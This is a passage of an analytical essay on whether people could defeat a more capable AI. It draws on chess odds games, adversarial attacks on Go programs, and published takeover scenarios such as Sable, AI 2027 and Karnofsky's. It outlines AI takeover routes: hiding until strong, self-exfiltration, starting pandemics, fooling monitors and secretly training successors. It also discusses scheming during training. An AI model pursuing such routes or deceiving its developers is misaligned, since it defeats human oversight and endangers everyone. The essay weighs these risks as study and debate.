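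| Leela's opponents at rook odds | Average rating | Time for each person | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players in Jerusalem | 2166 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |
| Top-50 grandmasters | 2714 | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |

A player's performance rating is the rating at which the Elo formula would have predicted their exact result. Leela's was nearly 600 points lower in Jerusalem, which the Leela Chess Zero project attributes to the time people had to think. A 600-point gap turns an even match into one in which the stronger player is expected to score 97 percent.

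Part of the difference probably has other causes. Leela allows early draws when it is far behind, which weaker players tend to accept while stronger players try to win. Its performance rating against the titled players in Jerusalem was 2417, which would reduce the difference to about 490 points. Many of the players were also young and improving, so their official ratings may have made Leela look weaker than it was.

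Even with plenty of time, people had to play very accurately to win. The chess site Lichess gives players an accuracy score by comparing their moves with Stockfish's analysis. Nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with a score below 97 percent, and some people lost with scores of 90 to 92. Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious mistake by its opponent made the game close, and then it usually won.

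A challenge in early 2026 showed how much an extra second a move can matter. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for one knight. At first, players had three minutes each with no added time, or a roughly equivalent limit, and Leela scored over 86 percent in about 300 games against strong players. The organisers then added one second a move to the three minutes. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games on those terms, and only grandmaster Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14, after losing on the first day. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the added second gave a winner over a minute more to think.

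If thinking time matters this much in a conflict with an AI, people would do far better with weeks to respond than with minutes. The outcome would then depend heavily on how early they noticed that something was wrong.

### How much of an advantage is enough

For decades, chess players assumed that a master with an extra rook and plenty of time would beat any computer. Before 2023, Joshi writes, even the best engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds. The Leela Chess Zero project now estimates that in slow games its engine is evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 who has an extra rook, or one rated about 2600 who has an extra knight.

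People had judged how large an advantage was safe from games against engines that nobody had designed to play from behind. titotal's nine wins out of ten were a fair measure of what Stockfish could overcome, but another program might overcome more. In blitz, a person now needs to be close to international master level to break even against Leela without its queen, so a player rated 1100 would almost certainly lose.

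A much larger material advantage can still protect the weaker player. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, beat Leela after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The reader thought that a superhuman search is much more powerful when there is a lot to search. With only a few pieces left, Leela had so few possible moves that the reader could check that each one was harmless. Removing the pieces had made the domain less rich as well as shrinking Leela's army.

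The best players probably also keep an advantage in slow games when they have an extra knight. Uri Blass, in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, expected them to beat Leela with that handicap in October 2025, a month before the Jerusalem event that Blass helped to organise. This fits the estimate that the break-even point is a rating of 2600, since the best players are rated well above that. Blass added that if top players scored 50 percent at some handicap, they would learn from the games and do better in a rematch. Members of the Leela team think that Leela will eventually beat the best players in slow games when it starts without a rook.

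Results from Leela's online games are less reliable than those from the organised matches, because people choose whether to play and for how long. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning often stop or move to a harder handicap, while those who are losing find it interesting and carry on. Many also copy Leela's fast pace, which makes them play worse. Since the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch, people may give up sooner than they would against another person. All of this makes Leela look stronger than it is. One person also played over a thousand games at one handicap, enough to distort the results for everyone with a similar rating.

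The odds games undermine the assumption, made in some arguments for the strong conclusion, that a large enough capability gap guarantees victory from any position. They also support the modest conclusion, because experienced players misjudged how much of an advantage was safe, even though people have studied the game for centuries and all the pieces are in plain view. Nobody can measure people's advantages over an AI even roughly, the way players add up the point values of pieces.

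### A hole in superhuman Go programs

An opponent can also be much better overall and still have a weakness that a weaker player can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such a weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program just to beat it. This attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, with access to the neural network's output for any position but not to its internal workings. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

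The attacker won 97 percent of games against KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 steps of search before each move, a setting the researchers judged much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 36 games out of 50 when it ran ten million steps, which would take over an hour a move on a powerful home computer.

The attacker is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which plays better than any professional. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. By the Elo formula, a score of 97 percent would put the attacker about 600 points above KataGo, but that rating would badly mispredict its results against people. Even a long record against one opponent can therefore mislead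 when someone has designed a player to exploit that opponent.

A person can use the same trick. The team's Go expert learned it from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Though the weaker player overall, the expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

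KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to the program's training in December 2022. The original attacker then lost all 50 games in one test against a version from May 2023. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 percent of games against that version when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough defences. The first was a May 2024 version of KataGo that had trained on many more such positions. The second was a version trained through nine rounds in which the attacker and defender were improved in turn. The third was a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the original design caused the weakness. New attackers beat these programs in 56, 42 and 78 percent of games respectively, even when each program ran 65,536 steps of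 search a move. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, but one new attack led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, and stopping any one known attack took little computation. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. Nobody has shown that this would work, but the results don't rule out that later programs have fixed the problem.

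A superintelligence could have weaknesses like KataGo's, and people might find them. They would probably need to search deliberately, since Go players had used KataGo for about three years without discovering this one. The attacker also had the great advantage of practising against a copy that never learned from its defeats. Developers can practise this way against an AI if they have its software, but an AI acting freely in the world might change its behaviour after the first successful attack. People could have similar weaknesses, and a capable AI might find one in human institutions that looks as obvious in hindsight as KataGo's does to a Go player.

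### Where board games differ from a real conflict

titotal argues that people would have a huge advantage over a rogue AI if they discovered it early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers. A reader replied that a deceptive AI would not reveal itself when it was at its weakest. If the AI can choose when to act, unlike a chess player whose game starts at an agreed time, the important question is how strong it could become before people noticed. Waiting would also be risky for the AI, because people might find out what it was doing, retrain it or build a stronger system in the meantime.

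Chess players also can't create new pieces, apart from promoting pawns. A reply to *Intelligence risk and distance to endgame* instead describes a game with very complicated rules and a 10,000 by 10,000 board. A person starts with 80,000 pieces and Deep Blue with 5. After five turns, the person has 79,999 pieces and Deep Blue has 13, because it uses moves that duplicate pieces, including one the person had never heard of.

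If Deep Blue's army keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 every five turns, and the person's stays about the same size, the number of turns before the armies are equal is

5 × log(80,000 / 5) / log(2.6) ≈ 51.

Doubling the person's original army would delay this by less than four turns. When one side grows exponentially, the other side's head start matters much less than how soon it responds. At turn five the person could still have destroyed all 13 pieces, if they had realised what was happening. But the example assumes that Deep Blue can keep multiplying without needing anything the person controls. An AI that needed more chips or electricity would usually have to buy them, steal them or persuade someone to provide them, and people could notice or refuse.

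People might also give an AI those resources willingly. One of Hoel's readers thought this more likely than an AI escaping from a box and conquering the world with robots. If people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems decide better, those systems could gain a strong position without fighting for it. Another reader pointed out that Alexander and Genghis Khan, who came closer than most people to conquering the world, both started as princes with a great deal of support. An AI could likewise seek human allies or work with other AIs. Hoel's argument is strongest against an AI that acts without help.

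The same reader thought an AI would probably decline the contest. Staying alive is much easier than conquering the world, and an AI that found a safe niche could avoid the enormous risks of a war. A chess engine has no such choice, because its only goal is to win the game. The strong conclusion therefore needs a reason to think an AI would want more than a safe niche could offer, or would see people as a threat.

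People also have options that chess players lack. A government can cut off a data centre's power or change the law during a conflict, whereas Leela's opponents could not take away another of its pieces halfway through a game. Tournament organisers also ban chess engines. Without that ban, a player with an extra rook could copy Stockfish's moves and almost certainly beat Leela. titotal suggests that people might similarly defeat a rogue AI with the help of a less intelligent one that they can control. This would help only if the less intelligent AI really is on their side and can understand the situation well enough.

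Xiong won the prize after a losing first day, and titotal needed about 50 games to beat Stockfish at rook odds. People might get no such practice against an AI, because the first serious defeat could be permanent. The AI would also have little practice. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes an argument that researchers testing an AI's safeguards can fail and try again, while an AI caught in a failed attempt would probably be much worse off.

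## What a detailed takeover scenario can and cannot show

People who think humanity's advantages would be enough often ask those who disagree how an AI would overcome those advantages. Nielsen recalls an AI investor complaining that "doomers" never "describe in convincing detail how things will go bad". The request is reasonable, since someone who says a bridge will collapse should be able to say which part will give way. But a good answer is harder to give about a superintelligence.

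### Why a convincing story is hard to tell

Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it harder to demonstrate AI risk with a detailed scenario. One is that publishing such a scenario could help someone carry it out. If a writer argued that an AI might find a cheap way for almost anyone to build an antimatter bomb, publishing working instructions would prove the point but also create the danger. Nielsen therefore thinks people should be glad of the vagueness that frustrated the investor.

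A strong enough warning can also look mistaken afterwards, because it leads people to avoid the disaster it describes. If someone around 1940 had shown convincingly that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them.

If people can describe a route to takeover in detail, then by definition it does not require superhuman intelligence. Someone who asks for a detailed account of how a superintelligence would win is therefore asking how a less capable opponent would win.

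A club player asked to write out a game in which Stockfish beats them can give Stockfish only moves that they can find themselves. They would not walk into a trap they understood, so to let Stockfish win, they have to make their own side play a move they know is bad. A reader could fairly object that nobody would play like that, but Stockfish would still win the real game.

In stories about an AI takeover, people often seem careless because the AI has to win by means that the writer understands. But the stories would also look contrived if an AI had no good way to win, so we can't tell from a contrived story whether a takeover is possible. We know from thousands of past games that the chess engine Stockfish would beat a human player, but we have no comparable evidence about an AI takeover.

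Even if people cannot predict how a more capable agent would outwit them, they can describe some plans that they could not carry out themselves. For example, anyone can describe a million expert programmers working together in perfect secrecy, although no human organisation could manage it. A writer can therefore state plainly what an AI would do and assume that its speed, skill or numbers would make the plan work. The reader then has to judge whether an AI would have those advantages.

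Nielsen stresses that these obstacles exist whether or not the danger is real, and that they hamper both sides. The lack of a concrete scenario can be a fair reason to doubt a risk from meteor strikes or natural pandemics. It is a weaker reason to doubt a risk from AI, because worried people have good grounds for not publishing a scenario and may be unable to think of the best one. Sceptics who refute every route anyone has described, or search for new ones as RAND did, still cover only routes that people can think of. Nielsen thinks this helps explain why so many people fall back on what their friends believe.

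### Scenarios as lower bounds

In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which an AI gets onto the internet, finds people who don't realise what they are dealing with, and uses them to make microscopic machines that can kill everyone at once. *Contra EY*, a sceptical reply, quotes him as calling this his "lower-bound model". He means that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would probably find something better, not that it would follow this particular plan. Bostrom meant the same by his own takeover story.

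A takeover scenario sets a lower bound on what an AI could do only if the AI could actually carry it out. If a chess player finds a forced checkmate in five moves, a stronger player may find one in three. But if the first player overlooked a defense, the five-move line does not show that a forced checkmate exists.

Yudkowsky thinks existing analyses of nanotechnology show that it could. Critics disagree. In an online exchange titled *What if he just said “Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?”*, one commenter argues that building the research facilities could easily take more than a year. The respondent accepts that the problem is extremely hard and that people won't solve it soon, but denies that an AI would need nanotechnology before it took over.

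That may be true, but then the danger does not depend on nanotechnology, and the case for the danger needs other support. If refuting a scenario never lowers someone's estimate of the danger, the estimate was not based on that scenario.

Suppose someone is 60 percent sure that a scenario would work, and thinks that if it wouldn't, there is a 70 percent chance that some other route would. Their overall estimate is

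0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

If a critic refutes the scenario, the estimate should fall to 0.70. Someone who puts the chance of another route at 0.95 starts at 0.98 and falls only to 0.95. Almost all of this person's confidence comes from a general belief that a capable enough planner will find some route. That belief might be justified, as it is for Stockfish in an ordinary game, but a critic should ask what evidence supports it instead of looking for more flaws in the scenario.

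Refutations can also be wrong. Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without enormous computers. He heard this objection less often after AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

### Multiplying steps and combining routes

Suppose a route has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The chance that the whole route works is

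0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

So a reader can find every step of a story plausible and still think that the story probably won't happen.

Adding detail to a story cannot make it more probable. "An AI overpowers people" is at least as likely as "an AI steals its own software, starts a pandemic and overpowers people in 2030", because whenever the longer statement is true, the shorter one is too. Yet the longer one is easier to picture. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, says in an interview with Filan (2026), *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that vague statements are more likely to be true but that a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument.

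A detailed story can still be a good reason to worry more. Someone who doubted that an AI had any coherent way to win may learn that there is at least one. They should then raise their estimate of the chance that an AI could win somehow, even if they give this particular story a 1 percent probability.

An AI would need only one route to work. If it had ten independent routes, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one would work is

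1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Someone could correctly judge that each of the ten would probably fail and still face a 40 percent risk overall.

But routes are rarely independent. Suppose all ten require the AI to act for months without anyone noticing, which it has a 10 percent chance of managing, and that each route then works half the time. Each route still has a 5 percent chance, but the chance that at least one works is now

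0.1 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.10.

If ten takeover routes each have a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works can be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent, depending on how the routes are related. An AI also might not get ten tries, because people who caught it attempting one route would start guarding the others.

Steps can also depend on one another, which may make a route more likely than it looks. If there is an 80 percent chance that an AI is good enough to pass all five steps, and a 20 percent chance that it would fail every one, then each step has an 80 percent chance of success, and so does the whole route.

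An AI doesn't have to follow the exact steps in a takeover scenario. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and the AI has two independent ways to complete each one, each with an 80 percent chance of working. If it can try the second way when the first fails, it has a 96 percent chance of completing each step and an 82 percent chance (0.96⁵) of completing all five. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a scenario therefore gives the probability of that particular scenario, which may be much lower than the probability that the AI succeeds.

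### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on a fictional AI called Sable. In Kraus's outline of the plot, Sable gets past its safeguards, steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. It starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and eventually covers the Earth with power plants.

The story is only an illustration. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares use it to suggest that even an AI like a "moderately genius human" would defeat people, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without breaks. This partly avoids the problem of describing a superhuman plan, since Sable, the AI in the story, does not start out far more capable than the people writing about it. The problem remains in the later chapters, where Sable invents new technology.

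Kraus finds the people in the story implausibly passive. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis when its training ends, yet its developers do no real safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt it uncritically. A plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. In reality, the UK's AI Security Institute already tests leading models and publishes the results. This makes the lack of testing in the story less plausible, but it doesn't show that such tests would expose an AI that was hiding its goals.

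Kraus also uses the story to look for defences. Tighter security at AI companies would make it harder for Sable to steal a copy of itself, and tighter security at laboratories would make it harder to start a pandemic. The cheap AI monitors he proposes would obstruct almost any route to takeover that needs secrecy, so an AI that learned to fool them would have many routes open at once. A story can help people find weak points like this even if it is very unlikely to come true.

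### AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the non-profit AI Futures Project, attempts to forecast how AI will develop. In the story, AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. When the leading company finds signs that its AI is misaligned, a committee must decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the company continues at full speed, and people hand more and more decisions to the AIs, which kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and aligns its AI.

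Kokotajlo, the lead author, wrote that the team was "highly uncertain" but hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". Lifland says they tried to choose the most likely course on the big questions, then had to fill in details they knew were unlikely, such as specific goals for the AI that he recalls rating at perhaps 10 or 20 percent likely.

Choosing the most likely event for every month could have made the scenario unrealistically ordinary. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, an ordinary month is always the best guess, but the chance of at least one extraordinary event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. Lifland thinks the scenario probably contains too few extraordinary events.

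He calls the outcome "overdetermined" once misaligned AIs are running everything, and says the biological weapon in the story is just one possible mechanism. But he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50 percent, so the outcome he considers overdetermined must be people's loss of control.

The AI in this scenario stays inside the company, whereas Sable steals a copy of itself. Lifland argues that an escaped AI would have far fewer computer chips and might get caught, while one that stayed could gain power as people came to rely on it. An AI that stayed could also secretly train its successor to serve its own goals. Preventing AIs from copying themselves out of a company might stop Sable but would do little to stop an AI that stayed.

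By writing the story, the team also learned what a good outcome would require. They tried to write an ending in which people had much more than a few months to solve alignment, but could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic. Their happier ending therefore depends on alignment being easy enough to solve quickly, though their failure to write a slower one doesn't show that it is impossible.

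The team has also run more than 30 role-playing exercises that begin at the scenario's April 2027, which the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes as the last point that feels anything like a robust prediction. The exercises end differently each time. The AI follows human intentions in some but not in others, and a few have ended in world war. This variation is a good reason not to rely on either written ending, though human players can't show what a superintelligence would do.

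The forecasts behind the story have moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says the team was never confident that AI would match top experts in 2027, though it thought 2027 was one of the likeliest years. When the story was published, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of this by 2028, and by January 2026 he had moved that date to the end of 2030. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought forward his forecast for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

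In its next update, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly again. The team judged that AI was advancing at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It thought the scenario had been right about coding in early 2026, but saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario. These checks help show how fast AI is improving, but nothing has yet tested the part of the scenario in which AIs take over.

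### Many AIs of human ability

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky imagined AIs that could do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and argued that there could be enough of them to defeat humanity.

Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky supposed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computation used for training could then run the AI for

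10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Those copies could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs could earn money, recruit human allies and wait for a good moment to act, as human rebels have done. His argument doesn't depend on the AIs finding strategies that nobody can foresee, so people can judge much of it using what they know about armies and revolutions. The superhuman part is the number of AIs, which people can try to estimate.

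Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and would work together to do it. One objection is that rival companies and governments would have their own AIs, so none could dominate. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if the AIs sided with one another against people. Lifland is less sure they would. He thinks misaligned AIs from different companies could probably cooperate, depending on how similar their goals were.

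Copies of a single AI might find it easier to cooperate, but an enormous number of them would have to keep the plot secret. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing it in a given year, people should expect about 300 warnings that year. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents but doubts that they would make the world stop using AI.

People could also switch off the computers. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs "would likely be able to find some way" to prevent this, so here he too relies on a method he can't specify. He does give examples, such as human allies who rent computers for the AIs. Readers can at least judge whether these examples would work, because the AIs in his argument are no smarter than people.

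Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also argues partly from numbers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He compares advanced AI to a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, but he doesn't describe a particular plan.

Amodei also writes that "we don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens", but he is referring to how an AI might come to behave destructively, not how it would win. For example, it might imitate the rebellious AIs in science fiction, take a moral idea to an extreme or conclude that it is playing a video game. His argument holds if any one of these possibilities comes true, just as an AI with many routes to takeover needs only one to work. But he gives no probability for any of them, and he rejects the idea that first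 principles make misalignment inevitable or even probable. The possibilities are also not independent, because developers who could reliably tell what an AI had learned in training might catch all of them.

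## Whether ignorance of an AI's strategy is a reason for alarm, for calm or for neither

People can be ignorant of what a capable AI wants, and they can also be ignorant of how it would get it. The chance that it takes over is

P(it seeks something that requires overpowering people) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries).

Not knowing the AI's routes affects only the second factor. Suppose someone puts the first factor at 0.02 and the second at 0.3, then raises the second to 0.9 after deciding that the AI probably has routes nobody has foreseen. Their estimate of the risk rises from 0.006 to 0.018. For someone who puts the first factor at 0.5, the same change raises the estimate from 0.15 to 0.45. Both estimates triple, but at 0.018 a takeover is still very unlikely, and even certainty that the AI would win would raise the first person's estimate only to 0.02.

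The chance that an AI would try to outwit people is connected to the chance that it would succeed if it tried, because an AI that saw no promising route might never try. Someone who learned that an AI had many good routes should therefore raise their estimates of both. Being unable to rule out such routes is much weaker evidence. It is a reason not to be sure that the chance of success is low, but it doesn't show that the chance is high.

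### Cowen's case for calm

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that uncertainty about AI should make people less impressed by predictions of disaster. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) points out that nobody had any real idea what printing would bring when it began. He recommends "radical agnosticism" and considers every specific scenario unlikely, including extinction. He also suspects that people who dwell on the subject talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a transformed but working society.

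The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), where "MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. The fallacy is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it'll be fine". Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, which should not comfort anyone.

Alexander tried three ways to improve Cowen's argument. The first is that things rarely wipe out humanity, so we should start from a very low figure. But the figure depends on what AI is compared with. It is low if AI is compared with major inventions since farming, none of which killed everyone, but higher if AI is compared with more intelligent human species, which by Alexander's count replaced their predecessors about a dozen times. (His count is loose, since some of those predecessors may have evolved into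 their successors.) The second is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1 percent chance. By that reasoning, the estimated danger from the starship would fall whenever someone thought of another harmless reason for its visit. The third is that a risk should be treated as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this to doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people when nobody had studied the question.

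These replies refute the inference from uncertainty to safety, but Cowen has other reasons for going ahead. He considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and answers that the long period of stability most Americans have known is ending anyway, so staying on the ground isn't an option. He also expects China to go ahead if America waits, and he supports work on making AI safe. People can dispute these claims about history and politics on their merits. Cowen is less consistent when he writes that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, since a radical agnostic has no basis for that forecast.

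How much people can foresee also depends on how far ahead they look. A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* objects that Cowen dismisses technical arguments about a technology's immediate effects because its long-term effects are hard to predict. Engineers can tell that a reactor design might melt down even if they don't know what nuclear power will do to society. *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* adds that Cowen also called recent AI progress unpredictable, although some people predicted it.

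By September 2026 Cowen was challenging people worried about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answers that they already have, mostly by advising people to buy shares in companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful will give much the same advice whether or not they fear human extinction.

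Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 percent. He also wrote that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, and that anyone with a different number needs a specific case for it. This rule fails when there are more than two possibilities. Someone who knew nothing about whether AI will kill everyone, take control but leave people alive, or leave people in control would have to give each outcome 50 percent, which adds up to 150 percent. Total ignorance therefore doesn't justify any particular number, and people who say 50 percent also need a case.

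### Getting danger out of ignorance

Not knowing how an AI would beat us also doesn't show that it will. People who can't think of a way for it to win might be facing an AI with hundreds of ways or with none. Failing to find one is slightly more likely if none exists, so on its own that failure can't be a reason for greater alarm. A beginner expects to lose to a chess champion because of the champion's record, and would expect to lose even if they could guess some of the champion's moves.

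Some writers have instead tried to argue from ignorance of an AI's goals that it would be dangerous, which would raise the first factor. In 2008 Yudkowsky used the word "antiprediction" for a claim that sounds bold but expresses how little the speaker knows. Suppose you know only that a process will take between one second and a century, and you think each tenfold range is equally likely. You should then be 95 percent sure that it will not take between one and three years. Similarly, the claim that a superintelligence will not want what people want could just mean that human wishes are a small part of a very large range of possible goals, though it may sound like a prophecy.

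But the result depends on how you spread the probability. The process has about an 11 percent chance of taking between 10 and 100 years if each tenfold range is equally likely, and a 90 percent chance if each year is equally likely. Someone who knew nothing about the process would have no reason to prefer either assumption. It is even less clear what spreading probability evenly over goals would mean.

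*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes a general pattern of argument in which, because there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed a version about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. An AI that earns high rewards without scheming needs fairly specific goals, but almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to pretend during training, so there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training.

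### Addition problems and lottery tickets

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so an astronomical number of rules fit all the examples but give wrong answers to other problems. A rule picked at random from those that fit would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. Yet the network generalised to problems it had not seen.

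Some networks fit their training examples but fail on new ones, and training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately looked for such networks and found many close to the one that ordinary training produced. The networks they found scored below 53 percent on new examples, where guessing would score 50, while the ordinarily trained network scored 98.5 percent.

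Counting lottery tickets gives the odds of winning because each ticket is equally likely to be drawn, but nothing makes training equally likely to produce each possible goal. If there were a million harmful goals for each harmless one, but training were a million times as likely to produce the harmless one as any particular harmful one, the odds of getting a harmful goal would be even.

Defenders of the argument accept that the possibilities need weighting, but say that the weights still favour bad goals. One reply to Belrose and Pope is that training favours simple rules, which explains why networks learn to add, but that a simple rule can leave the goal unspecified, so that whatever happens to be in the network at the start supplies it. Another part of the reply is that good results in training aren't evidence against scheming, because a capable schemer gives the right answers whatever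 its goal is. A wrong rule for addition, by contrast, eventually gives a wrong answer, which training corrects.

A critic in the same discussion cites a program trained to collect a coin in a video game. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end, the program learned to go right instead of going to the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training games, the problem went away, although countless strange rules would have fitted those games too. The defenders answer that this program could not scheme. They are right that it is weak evidence about AIs that can, but they assume the AI already understands its training and plans far ahead. Deceiving people also takes extra computation, which may make training less likely to produce it.

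Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI becomes more dangerous when it searches more powerfully for plans that serve some inner objective. They imagine a hospital system that generates surgical plans and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect a search through more plans to turn up odd ones that fool the second program, such as having staff clean the operating theatre all day and never operate, but not a plan to blackmail the hospital. Their expectation is plausible for a system that rates plans by their resemblance to old cases, but less so for one that can work out what its plans would do.

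"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" concludes that the chance of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Its criticism of counting arguments doesn't justify a figure that low, because refuting an argument for a danger removes a reason to expect it but doesn't show that it is very unlikely. The essay also gives some evidence that scheming is unlikely, such as a tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, but it only sketches this evidence.

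Alex Turner, a researcher who has also argued against counting arguments, still puts the chance of doom at 25 percent, according to Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. He also thinks that technical work on alignment is going better than expected. His estimate is consistent with rejecting counting arguments, because there can be other reasons to worry about what an AI will want.

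### Unknown threats and unknown solutions

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could say today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Vinge had much the same problem when he tried to write a character smarter than himself. The physicist David Deutsch thinks that forecasts which ignore this limit lean towards pessimism, since a forecaster can see existing problems but can't include solutions that nobody has thought of yet. On this view, people who can't foresee an AI's attacks can't foresee their own defences either.

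Nielsen gives examples from his own lifetime of threats that were mostly overcome. In the 1970s and 1980s many people expected population growth to end in calamity, but birth control, urbanisation and better food production mostly removed the danger. An international treaty largely dealt with the hole in the ozone layer. He sees a kind of hubris in pessimism, because it is easy to confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". For decades he expected unforeseen progress to make worries about AI obsolete too, but by 2023 he thought the problem was getting rapidly worse.

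None of the earlier problems involved an opponent. Suppose an AI is looking for a way to attack, people are looking for the defence that would stop it, and each is equally likely to succeed in any given week. The chance that the AI gets there first is 1/2. If the AI searches nine times as fast, the chance is

9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9.

If people then get tools that make their search eight times as fast, it falls to 9/17, or about 0.53. Nobody can say in any of these cases what either side will discover. The symmetry holds only when the two sides are about equally good at discovering things, so it fails when people have nothing to offset a large capability gap. Real contests would also depend on who started first, and people may not know that they are in a race.

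Deutsch would question the gap in understanding between people and a more capable AI. He holds that human minds are universal, meaning they can come to understand anything any mind can, which would leave an AI with advantages only in things like speed and memory. If he is right, people could eventually understand every plan an AI makes, but that might be too late. Strong chess players with 90 minutes on the clock did far better against Leela than stronger players with three, so people can lose to moves they are capable of understanding if they have too little time.

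The symmetry is more convincing for the first factor. As long as no AI is much more capable than people, researchers looking for ways to give AI good goals have no superhuman opponent working against them. Someone who can't think how to align a superintelligence should therefore be slow to conclude that doing so is impossible. But the researchers have limited time, because other people are making AI more capable.

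Nielsen also points out that solving the problem once would not be enough, since other developers could use the same ideas to build less safe systems. Suppose each of 50 superintelligent AIs independently has a 2 percent chance of seeking something that requires overpowering people. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The chance that one of them succeeds may be much lower, because the other 49 could help stop it. Nielsen dislikes the phrase "probability of doom" because it makes people fatalistic about an outcome that depends on their choices. The same caution applies to both factors here, because they are estimates of what will happen if people act in a certain way.

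### What training gives an AI a reason to do

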